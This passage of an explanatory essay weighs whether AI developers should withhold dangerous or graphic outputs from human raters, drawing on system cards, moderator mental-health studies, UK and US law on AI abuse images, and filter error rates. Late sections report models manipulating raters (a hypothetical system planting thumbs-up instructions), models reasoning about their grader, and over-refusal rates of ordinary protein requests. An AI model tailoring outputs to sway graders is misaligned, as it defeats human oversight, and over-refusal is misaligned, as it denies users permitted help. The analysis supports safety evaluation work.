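Raters from one vendor have also all passed the same checks, whether those checks are good or bad. Suppose nine in ten vendors hire only trustworthy people, but 1% of raters at the tenth would leak. The average p is still 0.1%. If a developer picks one vendor at random and uses 1,000 of its raters, the chance of a leak is about 10%, far below the 63% in the table. But if it has picked the bad vendor, it should expect about ten leakers. With only three raters, the shared vetting barely changes the chance of a leak.

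The value of p may also be higher among red-teamers than in the general population, because people who want dangerous information can seek out the job. Anthropic admitted that many of its vendors could not have stopped them.

The formula also treats each output separately, but one person may read many. If a developer shows each of 100 hazardous outputs to three new readers, 300 people see them, and with p at 0.1% the chance of at least one leak is 26%. If the same three people read all 100, the chance is 0.3%, assuming each person either is a leaker or isn't. However, a leaker among them could take all 100 outputs.

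### Why review draws in people who could use the information

A lay rater can tell that a reply is about poison gas, but usually can't tell whether the instructions would work, which is often what the developer needs to know. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that expert reviewers had found errors of scale by a factor of ten or more in the model's answers, and figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. People who didn't know how to challenge the model were less likely to catch its errors and tended to carry them forward.

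Anthropic therefore recruited specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. They mostly used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, developed catastrophic scenarios with its help, and rated the results on two scales. Uplift, or how much the model helps, runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). Feasibility runs from 0 to 3, where 3 means that a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes, so giving a 3 requires an expert to read the plan.

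The specialists also contribute knowledge of their own. Anthropic's STEM fellows, who tried to design a dangerous agent with the model, found they needed their expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Their plans had large gaps, and reviewers rated them only marginally feasible. But a transcript of such a session contains the expert's knowledge as well as the model's answers, so it can be more hazardous than anything the model would write for a novice.

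Adding specialists would make the ratings more reliable but the review riskier. Two of the chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Asking another 20 people could settle such a disagreement, but when the output is a weapons plan, it would also give the plan to 20 more people trained to understand it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless encourages Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations.

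Mistakes can go unnoticed for longer when too few people see hazardous information. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who announced a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, but this also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins.

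### Testing with safer substitutes

Researchers often avoid the worst hazards by testing models on tasks that resemble the dangerous one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to or borders on the dangerous material. Before publication, experts removed questions that would reveal sensitive information, and the team checked the benchmark against US export rules. A program can mark the answers, so nobody has to read what a model writes.

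The filtering had to come before release, because nobody can withdraw a benchmark once it is public. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still used WMDP two years later to test a way of removing dangerous knowledge from models. Filtering also requires people to read the unfiltered questions. The WMDP paper lists more than 50 authors, though some may not have seen the rejected material.

A safer substitute gives weaker evidence about the real danger. A model might know facts that border on weapons research but be unable to plan an experiment, or the reverse. Anthropic plans to stop using an automated test in which models design DNA that would get past manufacturers' safety screening. It has come to doubt the test, whose grader can pass a design that would not produce a working virus and reject an approach that might.

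Another option is to test the same skills on a beneficial task, so that nobody has to write down an attack. In an exercise for the Mythos 5.1 system card, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. If general biologists with AI can match specialists in planning a defence, they may also be able to match them in planning an attack. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. With only five teams, this is suggestive at most, and defence and attack may require different skills.

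### Legal limits on showing outputs

US law restricts who may see certain information, even to rate an AI's output. Congress created the category "restricted data" in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and redefined it in 1954. It now covers information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, and about producing the nuclear material they need, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the information, so lawyers describe such information as "born secret". An accurate weapon design from a chatbot might therefore be restricted from the moment the chatbot writes it. Criminal penalties for passing it on depend on whether the person intended, or had reason to believe, that it would be used to harm the United States or benefit another country.

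It is unclear how the Act applies to AI-generated text, or even to human authors. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author had relied largely on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the injunction was valid.

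A developer may also be unable to tell whether a nuclear output is restricted, because the people who know aren't free to say. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes one way around this. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested the models itself and gave Anthropic only high-level measures and guidance.

Export law covers a much wider range of technology. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country and may require a licence. Letting them view it on a screen can be enough. Separate rules for military technology work in much the same way. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, so the restriction depends on a rater's immigration status as well as location. Sending a controlled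 output to a rater in another country is an ordinary export.

The regulations do not control information that is already published. This exemption probably covers a chatbot reply that repeats a textbook, but it is less clear whether it covers a reply that combines public sources with an unpublished step.

Biological information is often less restricted. Lewis and colleagues note that US policy since 1985 has been to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. When they wrote in 2018, the government's policy on research with dangerous uses covered only seven kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms, and hazardous work could easily fall outside those limits. The Dutch government tried to use export controls after a virologist in Rotterdam made a strain of bird flu contagious between mammals, but critics have called such controls inappropriate for biology.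 A developer that keeps a dangerous biological output from raters is therefore often judging the risk itself, without a clear legal rule to follow.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

Sceptics can point out that much of this information is already public, and that most raters couldn't use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the second claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models without safety filters. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

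The AI did not significantly change how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning, one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices knew too little to recognise bad answers.

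This is good evidence that most ordinary raters would gain little from a single dangerous reply. The participants had up to 156 hours to question the models, and most still failed. They also had a laboratory and supplies, which someone planning an attack would need to obtain.

But the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

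Models have also improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. That threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic did not judge that Opus 5.5 had reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons.

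The trial and the company's decision are compatible because Hong and colleagues measured how much older models helped the average novice, while Anthropic applies its threshold as a precaution. Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1, which performed similarly to Opus 5.5, passed the threshold. A laboratory trial of current models would be more informative than either the earlier trial or the decision.

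The argument that everything is already public is weaker, because even a reply made entirely from public facts can show which of a thousand papers matter. Bostrom had this hazard in mind when he warned against assuming that public ideas are harmless to repeat. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2, meaning it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. A model that only repeated textbooks would score 0 on their scale.

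Some people are looking for this kind of help, so a leaked output could reach someone who wants it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse and conventional weapons development among the kinds of malicious activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases were attempts to use Claude for harm and don't show how often raters have similar aims. A rater who can't grow a cell culture may be harmless alone but can still post a screenshot where a trained biologist will see it.

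## How badly does rating graphic material harm reviewers, and when is viewing it illegal?

Graphic material can harm the raters who view it, whereas most raters who read a weapons recipe are unharmed. Some graphic material is also a crime even to view. The best evidence on the harm comes from content moderators, who decide what websites should remove and were reviewing such material at scale long before most AI raters.

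### How looking can injure someone

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a lasting reaction to a frightening event, with symptoms such as intrusive memories, flashbacks and avoidance of reminders. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) explain in *I've Seen Enough* how it can develop in someone who was never in danger. A person who survives a car crash may come to fear things that were present at the time, such as the junction or the sound of brakes. People also learn fear by watching what happens to others, so someone who sees a bad crash on television may sensibly start avoiding the junction where it happened. This kind of learning involves the amygdala, a part of the brain that also helps people learn from direct threats. A moderator may watch hundreds of such scenes a day, and the job itself is usually the only thing they could avoid in response.

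Psychiatrists recognised this harm in 2013 in DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual. A diagnosis of PTSD requires a qualifying traumatic experience, which can include "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events. Exposure through a screen counts only if it is part of someone's work, so an execution video can meet this requirement for a moderator but not for a teenager who comes across it at home.

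A PTSD diagnosis requires symptoms as well as qualifying exposure. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD, and watching such an event is generally less likely to cause lasting illness than being in direct danger.

The manual's wording doesn't clearly cover AI outputs, because it refers to details of traumatic events and a generated picture may show something that never happened. Raters can't always tell whether a picture is real, and a convincing fake may be as frightening as a real one. The moderators in this study reviewed ordinary online content, so their results don't show whether knowing that a picture is fake protects the viewer.

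### What the moderators reported

Gauthier and colleagues collected their data between June 2021 and August 2024. Microsoft paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis. The larger sample was 166 moderators reached through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. About two thirds had reviewed child abuse, and most earned $30,000 a year or less.

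The smaller sample came from the Seattle area and included 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support without expecting to see anything distressing. The two groups were similar in age, education, pay and working hours.

Everyone completed standard questionnaires. The PTSD questionnaire covers symptoms over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 4, and a total of at least 27.5 indicates probable PTSD. The depression questionnaire covers nine symptoms and is scored from 0 to 27, with 10 or more suggesting major depression. Another covers physical complaints that often accompany stress, such as headaches and stomach trouble. The table shows the share of each group that met each threshold.

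| Questionnaire result | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

In the Seattle sample, the differences in PTSD and depression could be due to chance. The differences in physical symptoms and drinking were larger than chance would readily explain, though the comparison group did worse on drinking.

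A questionnaire can only flag people who may have a disorder. In Seattle, trained interviewers also assessed each participant against the full diagnostic criteria, and licensed psychologists reviewed their judgements. Five of the 19 moderators had scored above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but the interviewers found that only one currently had it. If the same ratio held in the international sample, about 9 of the 166 moderators would have PTSD instead of 43. Five people are far too few to establish that ratio, but the study doesn't support the claim that a quarter of moderators have PTSD.

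The interviewers also rated the severity of PTSD symptoms from 0 to 80. The moderators' average was 1.5 standard deviations higher than the other group's (d = 1.50), where a standard deviation measures the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large.

The figure is less alarming than it looks, because the moderators averaged only about 5 points out of 80. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying traumatic experience, and all 19 moderators qualified because their work counted as one. In the comparison group of 26, the interviewers identified only one such person, although most of the group had reported a traumatic event on the questionnaire. That person scored 1, and the other 25 were counted as zeros. The gap therefore partly reflects who was eligible for a score. Because the comparison group's scores hardly varied, a difference of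 a few points produced a very large d. Three months later the gap was somewhat smaller, at d = 1.21.

Depression may be the more serious problem. Interviewers diagnosed a current mood disorder in three of the moderators and nobody in the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues report this as 8.22 times the risk, but calculating a ratio against a group with no cases requires a statistical adjustment, so the exact number means little. Eleven moderators (57.9%) had suffered major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven people in the comparison group (26.9%). Nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may already have been ill. At the three-month follow-up, the groups no longer differed significantly on depression.

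The sampling could have made moderation look more or less harmful than it is. Only current moderators took part, so the study missed anyone who had quit because of the work. But distressed moderators may have been more eager than others to join a study of mental health. Some took part during the pandemic, when many people were isolated. The comparison group worked in customer support, which is also stressful, so a calmer group might have made moderation look worse.

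The comparison group is also the study's closest match to ordinary AI raters. Nearly a third of its members scored above the threshold for depression, which suggests that removing graphic material wouldn't make data work healthy.

### Is it the material or the job?

The hours that moderators spent on distressing content did not clearly predict their PTSD or depression. Stress, frequent negative thoughts and avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, were better predictors. Moderators who rated their workplace culture as poor also tended to be more depressed, though not to have more severe PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on working conditions and individual responses, not on the amount of exposure alone.

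The evidence doesn't show that a good workplace prevents harm from three hours of violent video, though it seems to favour better conditions over withholding. If it did show this, a developer should improve the workplace and keep the ratings.

One reason is that the moderators spent similar amounts of time on distressing material. Most spent about four hours a day or less, probably because employers limited it. A study would also struggle to show that smoking more does more damage if everyone in it smoked 10 to 12 cigarettes a day. Earlier surveys of moderators by Spence and colleagues did find greater distress among those who saw disturbing content more often.

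Some of the best predictors are close to symptoms themselves. People who often think "I am a failure" tend to score high for depression because depressed people think that way. Negative thoughts also predicted worse scores three months later, but this could be the same illness continuing.

Workplace culture is easier for an employer to change, but its link with depression was modest. Participants rated it on a scale from 13 to 91 by answering questions about things such as access to mental health support. In the international sample, each additional point was associated with a depression score 0.09 points lower. A workplace rated 20 points higher would therefore be associated with a score about 1.8 points lower on the 27-point depression scale, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 3.2.

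By the same calculation, each daily hour of exposure is associated with a score 0.27 points higher. A moderator with no exposure would be expected to score about 0.8 points lower than one with the average three hours, but the plausible range runs from 2 points lower to slightly higher. The ranges for the two changes overlap so much that we can't tell from the study which would help more. Both figures are also correlations, and moderators who are already depressed may judge their employers more harshly.

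A developer can both improve raters' working conditions and send them fewer graphic outputs. In the condition for withholding, n × h > V, better conditions reduce h, the average harm of one exposure, while sending fewer graphic outputs reduces n, the number of exposures. If a reward model already scores pictures of severed limbs reliably, another rating of one has almost no value, and the availability of a counsellor is a poor reason to collect it. Good conditions matter most for outputs that someone does need to see.

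### Protecting people who have to look

Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting the time people spend on distressing content each day and week, and giving them longer periods on other work when needed. They suggest changing how software displays images and plays sound to make the material less vivid and reduce intrusive memories. Software could also monitor signs of strain, such as slower reactions, or include questions about how distressed workers feel. They want to prevent employers from linking the answers to individuals, since workers who fear losing shifts are unlikely to answer honestly.

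The study also recommends supportive teams and brief training in how to challenge negative thoughts. Similar training has helped people in other settings, but the study only observed moderators, and it calls for trials of its proposed changes.

A daily limit on viewing means that more people have to see the material. If a project has 600 hours of violent video to rate each week, it needs 15 raters working 40 hours each, but 40 raters if each is limited to 15 hours. The limit reduces the total harm only if later hours hurt a rater more than earlier ones. If every hour does the same damage, the limit only spreads that damage more evenly.

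Dividing the work among many raters also conflicts with the best protection against leaks, which is to have very few readers. A developer can usually assign many raters to gore and only a handful to toxins. Neither approach works well for an output that is both distressing and dangerous, such as an illustrated torture manual, because adding raters to spread the distress also gives more people the instructions.

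Confidentiality may also make distress worse. In the international sample, moderators who had talked to fewer people about their job had more severe PTSD and depression, though silence may not be the cause, since people who feel worse may talk less. Pendse and colleagues note that many moderators must sign non-disclosure agreements and that companies encourage or require red-teamers to keep the faults they find secret. An employer can forbid workers to repeat a dangerous prompt and still let them talk to a partner or therapist about an awful day.

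### What red-teamers face that moderators don't

Unlike a moderator, who reviews what somebody else has made, a red-teamer helps to make the material. Pendse and colleagues call this work interactional labour. For example, a red-teamer testing whether a model will write racist propaganda may spend the morning adopting the views and coded language of a white supremacist.

Red-teaming can cause moral injury, which is guilt or shame at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's deepest beliefs. Moderators can feel it too, but red-teamers have themselves typed the requests that produced the material. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers describe persistent guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and a constant sense of being on guard.

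Pendse and colleagues draw on research into people who have committed real violence to explain why taking part might be worse than watching. US veterans who killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have raised rates of depression and anxiety. These comparisons are weak because red-teamers know that nobody is dying.

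A virtual reality experiment is closer to their situation. Participants repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study by giving electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker in participants who communicated with her only by text. This makes it plausible that abusing or manipulating a chatbot is unpleasant even when people know what it is. But stress during an experiment is much less serious than a lasting disorder.

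The earliest evidence from a company is more reassuring. In 2022, Anthropic asked people who had red-teamed its early language models about their well-being, and they generally felt positive about the tasks. But those models produced only text, and people who found the work upsetting may have done less of it or stopped. Pendse and colleagues accept the result but point out that other red-teamers have had much worse experiences.

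Many people enjoy spending an afternoon trying to trick a chatbot into swearing, but six months of asking an image generator for mutilated bodies probably isn't fun. Gauthier and colleagues think that repeated exposure and poor support could cause similar problems in red-teaming, though they didn't study red-teamers. There is good reason to expect that some red-teamers will be harmed, but no sound basis yet for saying how many.

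Red-teamers can also do more to protect themselves than the comparison with moderators suggests. They control the conversation, so they can often stop once a model has clearly failed. A developer testing whether an image generator will depict torture may not need 200 examples. Pendse and colleagues also look to actors, therapists and war photographers for ways of coping. The parallel with actors seems the most useful, because a red-teamer who has been playing a predator may need a deliberate way to leave the role before going home.

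### When opening an image is a crime

The law restricts who may have images of child sexual abuse, so a rater's willingness and excellent support are not enough to make rating them legal. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in Britain even if an AI system generated them. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, whether or not they were made with a camera.

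English law has no separate offence of viewing an indecent image of a child, but in practice it can be hard to view one lawfully. Courts have held that someone who knowingly opens such an image on a computer "makes" a copy of it, which is an offence. Showing one to another person is also an offence. A company that sends such an image to a rater could therefore commit an offence, and so could a rater who opens it knowing what it is.

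A rater who receives an image without asking for it, and doesn't keep it for an unreasonable time, has a defence to a charge of possession. But a red-teamer who asked a model for the image can hardly use that defence.

The law can also apply to text. Possessing an item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children has been an offence since 2015. The 2026 Act extends this to guidance on creating abuse images with AI. A red-teamer who persuades a chatbot to write such a guide may end up possessing one.

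Governments ban artificial images of child abuse partly because they harm real children. According to the factsheet, offenders use them to groom and blackmail children, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, discovered a page linking to AI models that imitated 128 named victims. A rater who views such an image can wrong the child in it, much as a stranger who reads a private conversation wrongs the person who wrote it.

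The ban is a serious obstacle to safety testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written while the 2026 Act was still a bill, explains that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether an AI system can produce these images. Older law excuses people who possess or show an image for a "legitimate reason", or who need to make one to prevent or investigate a crime. A developer might argue that its tests qualify, but it could not confirm this without risking prosecution.

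If a model generates an illegal image, having a machine judge score it instead of a human doesn't solve the legal problem, because the company has still made the image and may be storing it. With other exposure hazards, the harm begins when a person looks. A developer can comply with the law only by testing in a way that never produces the image, or by getting permission.

### What Britain's testing law allows

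Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The Act doesn't authorise anyone by itself. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and each tester then needs an authorisation. A company that begins testing without one can rely only on the older exceptions.

The defence can cover offences including making, showing and possessing abuse images. It can also cover extreme pornography, sexual images of adults made without their consent, and written guides to child abuse. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions. The memorandum justifies the power to create this crime by the risk that an authorised tester might seriously neglect the safety rules.

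The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as the testers ministers have in mind. The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* reports that a group of experts would help design safeguards against leaks, and that the NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted testing to be compulsory. The Act lets ministers permit tests but doesn't require developers to carry them out.

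The definition of testing may also be too narrow to cover some of the ways developers use ratings. It covers investigating whether someone made or adapted a system to create illegal material, and testing whether a system can be used to create it. Ten images might be enough to show that a model's safeguards fail, but a developer might want thousands of rated images to train a reward model or a filter, and it is less clear that this is testing. The Act does include activities "in connection with" a test, so much will depend on the regulations and the conditions of each authorisation.

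The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a system designed or altered to generate child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in late July 2026. According to the factsheet, it targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. But safety researchers sometimes retrain a model to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Doing that with abuse images would closely resemble adapting a model to produce them, so these researchers would especially need an authorisation. The offence has its own defences for preventing or investigating crime, and for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

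Britain lets a small group of specialists view child sexual abuse images for the public's benefit. Ofcom describes the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as the only organisation outside law enforcement with access to the government's database of these images, and its staff have graded more than two million of them. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025.

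An analyst's viewing of an image can be unusually valuable because it can spare many other people from seeing it. Once the image is in the database, websites can recognise copies by their digital fingerprint, or hash, and remove them automatically. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains that no reviewer then has to look at them. If people upload the same picture 1,000 times, one viewing by an analyst could replace 1,000 by moderators.

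AI developers benefit much less from this fingerprint-matching system. A newly generated image has no match in the database, and its fingerprint is little help in detecting the next image the model produces. Grading a few outputs can still reveal that a model is unsafe or help train a filter, but it protects later viewers less directly.

### How American law differs

Constitutional protection of speech makes American law on artificial images more complicated. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show children in sexual situations, and Congress passed a narrower law the next year. Federal law now treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real child or has been altered to show an identifiable child. Another statute covers obscene images of children, including drawings, even if the child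 doesn't exist. In Britain, prosecutors need only show that a pseudo-photograph is indecent, which is a lower standard than obscenity.

The US Constitution may also protect some private possession. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man accused of keeping obscene AI-generated images of children at home, citing a 1969 Supreme Court decision on obscene material in the home. The judge let charges of producing and distributing images go ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* that British law would not accommodate such a ruling.

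An American developer gains little from the freedom to keep such material privately at home, because its system would produce the images and the developer would send them to raters.

Federal law offers a narrow defence to people who possess fewer than three images of child pornography. They must promptly destroy the images or report them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This suits a rater who comes across an image by accident during ordinary work, but not a red-teamer who deliberately generates 50 and asks a colleague to check them. As of 2025, Congress had not created a general defence for AI safety testing like the one Britain has now made possible.

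A British authorisation would not protect a company's staff in California. A developer with offices in both countries would probably have to keep the whole test in Britain, including the servers that generate the images and everyone who looks at them.

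## Are the outputs that most need rating the least safe to rate?

Step 5 of the argument for withholding is that the outputs that harm readers most are often the ones whose rating matters most. Testing this requires measuring the need for a rating and the hazard of exposure separately. The need is the chance that the rating would change a decision, multiplied by the loss that the change would avoid. The hazard is the chance that exposure does harm, multiplied by the size of the harm. The condition for withholding is n × h > V, where n × h is the hazard and V is the need.

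The table gives three invented cases in arbitrary units.

| Output | Need | Hazard | Worth rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a subtle security fault | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 0.1% × 5,000 = 5 | Yes |
| Obviously graphic image | 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 | 1 | No |
| Novel weapons-relevant design | 30% × 10,000 = 3,000 | 5% × 100,000 = 5,000 | No |

Suppose the program handles payments and the fault would let a thief divert them. A rating will rarely change whether anyone uses the program, but a missed fault is expensive and few raters would exploit one. The image answers a request for gore, so the developer already knows how it would be rated, and looking at it would only leave the rater with a bad memory. A rating of the weapons-relevant design could well lead the developer to restrict the model, but the loss this would avoid is smaller than the harm from a leak, because the developer has other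 safeguards and evidence and nobody can take back a leaked design.

Step 5 is true of these three outputs, since the image has the least need for rating and the least hazard, the program has more of both, and the design has the most. But only the program is worth showing to anybody, because its need is four times its hazard.

The verdict on the design would also reverse if the chance of harm fell below 3%. If each reader had a 0.1% chance of leaking the design and every leak ended in harm, 50 readers would create about a 5% chance of harm. Three readers would create a 0.3% chance, making the hazard 300, a tenth of the need. An output that is unfit for ordinary review can therefore still be worth showing to three people.

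The need for a rating can also fall sharply after one reading. If an expert finds that the model can produce workable designs, the developer has a reason to restrict it, and the chance that another reading changes the decision might drop from 30% to 1%. The need would then be 100, while the hazard of reading a second, different design would still be 5,000.

### What links need to hazard

Correctness links the need to rate technical content with the danger of showing it to evaluators. A weapon design is dangerous to leak if it works, and the developer wants to find out whether it works. The link is strongest for outputs that are new and plausible, since a rating adds little when the developer already knows that a recipe works or that it is nonsense.

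Developers' tests follow this pattern. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework, separates public tests from private ones that "directly map to harmful biological agents" or to deliberate stand-ins for them. For chemistry, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses part of WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark whose makers removed sensitive questions. The report warns that a higher score alone does not show that the model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

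Training can favour outputs that sway raters, and these persuasive outputs are both the least safe to rate and the ones where a sound rating would correct the most. Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* gives an extreme example in which a system writes what look like routine instructions telling contractors to enter a thumbs up as an attention check. The essay treats such tricks as more speculative than milder ways of appealing to human biases.

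Some models consider how they will be graded or rewarded in their written-out reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which it calls "verbalized metagaming". Such reasoning does not necessarily lead to a manipulative answer, but it makes it more plausible that a model would tailor its answers to the grader.

However, a persuasive output also makes its own rating less useful. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers were about 40% less likely to catch a wrong answer about a story after the model was trained than before. Persuasion raises the potential loss and lowers the chance that a rating will prevent it, so an ordinary rating of a highly persuasive output can be of little use even when it is important to judge that output correctly.

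For graphic content, how much an output needs a human rating is only weakly linked to how distressing it is to view. If a user asks for a picture of a beheading and the system returns a picture instead of a refusal, the developer can usually judge the output without looking at it, or have a classifier (a model that sorts outputs into categories) confirm the judgement. Some images need a person's judgement, such as a surgical illustration that resembles torture, but the goriest images are often the easiest to classify.

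Outputs can fall into any combination of need and hazard:

| | Low hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **High need** | A plausible but wrong drug dose in a medical answer | A novel weapons-relevant design |
| **Low need** | A choice between two good soup recipes | An obviously graphic image |

The drug dose and the graphic image are counterexamples to step 5. A wrong dose could injure many patients, but checking it doesn't harm the doctor. The same is true of a mistake in a bridge calculation or a tax return. Many of a developer's most valuable ratings are probably of outputs like these, which are safe to rate. Step 5 describes advanced work on weapons and hacking fairly well, but not outputs in general.

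### Giving the lowest score unread

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that withholding outputs from raters has any downside. An output too dangerous for a trained rater is presumably too dangerous for a user as well. The developer already knows it deserves the lowest score, so software can flag it and assign that score without anyone reading it. Training then makes similar outputs rarer, which also exposes raters to fewer hazards.

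This works well for the graphic image because it keeps nearly all the value of a rating and spares the rater. It also suits any question that depends only on whether the system complied. For example, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 15 biological requests that any safe system should refuse. Its public files omit the wording of the requests, and a program searched the first 600 characters of each reply for refusal phrases.

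On a separate sample of 150 prompts, the program agreed with a panel of AI judges 97.3% of the time. Seven models refused the harmful requests in all 75 attempts, while three refused only once. The developers of those three can penalise the answers without knowing whether they were accurate.

The proposal is much less effective against bad outputs that persuade raters they are good. A filter would have to recognise these outputs as misleading, and if it could do that reliably, the developer would hardly need raters. Giving every persuasive output the lowest score would also penalise correct, well-argued answers.

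### When the flag is wrong

When dangerous outputs are rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly safe ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's biology answers is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous answers but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags 95 dangerous ones and 4,995 safe ones, so 98% of the lowest scores go to harmless answers. In a red-teaming exercise where one answer in five is dangerous, only about 17% of the answers it flags would be safe. The proposal is therefore much better suited to red-teaming than to ordinary conversations.

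Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 shows how broad a cautious filter can be. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including many in a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. A less capable model answered the blocked queries instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Anthropic soon fixed that.

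In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. The company says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. If a developer had used the original filter to give lowest scores on the same requests, roughly 85 of every 100 such scores would have gone to requests that Anthropic now lets through.

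Wrongly blocking a request is a less serious mistake than mis-scoring an answer in training. A company can retune a filter without changing the model, but a model trained on wrong scores has already learned from them. Scoring errors are also hard to find, because nobody reads the flagged outputs. A reward model trained on the default scores would predict low scores for harmless answers that resemble the flagged ones.

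The likely result is a system that refuses too much. *RefusalBench* measured this with 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task stayed the same within each set, but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

| Model | Ordinary human proteins | Most hazardous targets |
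|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

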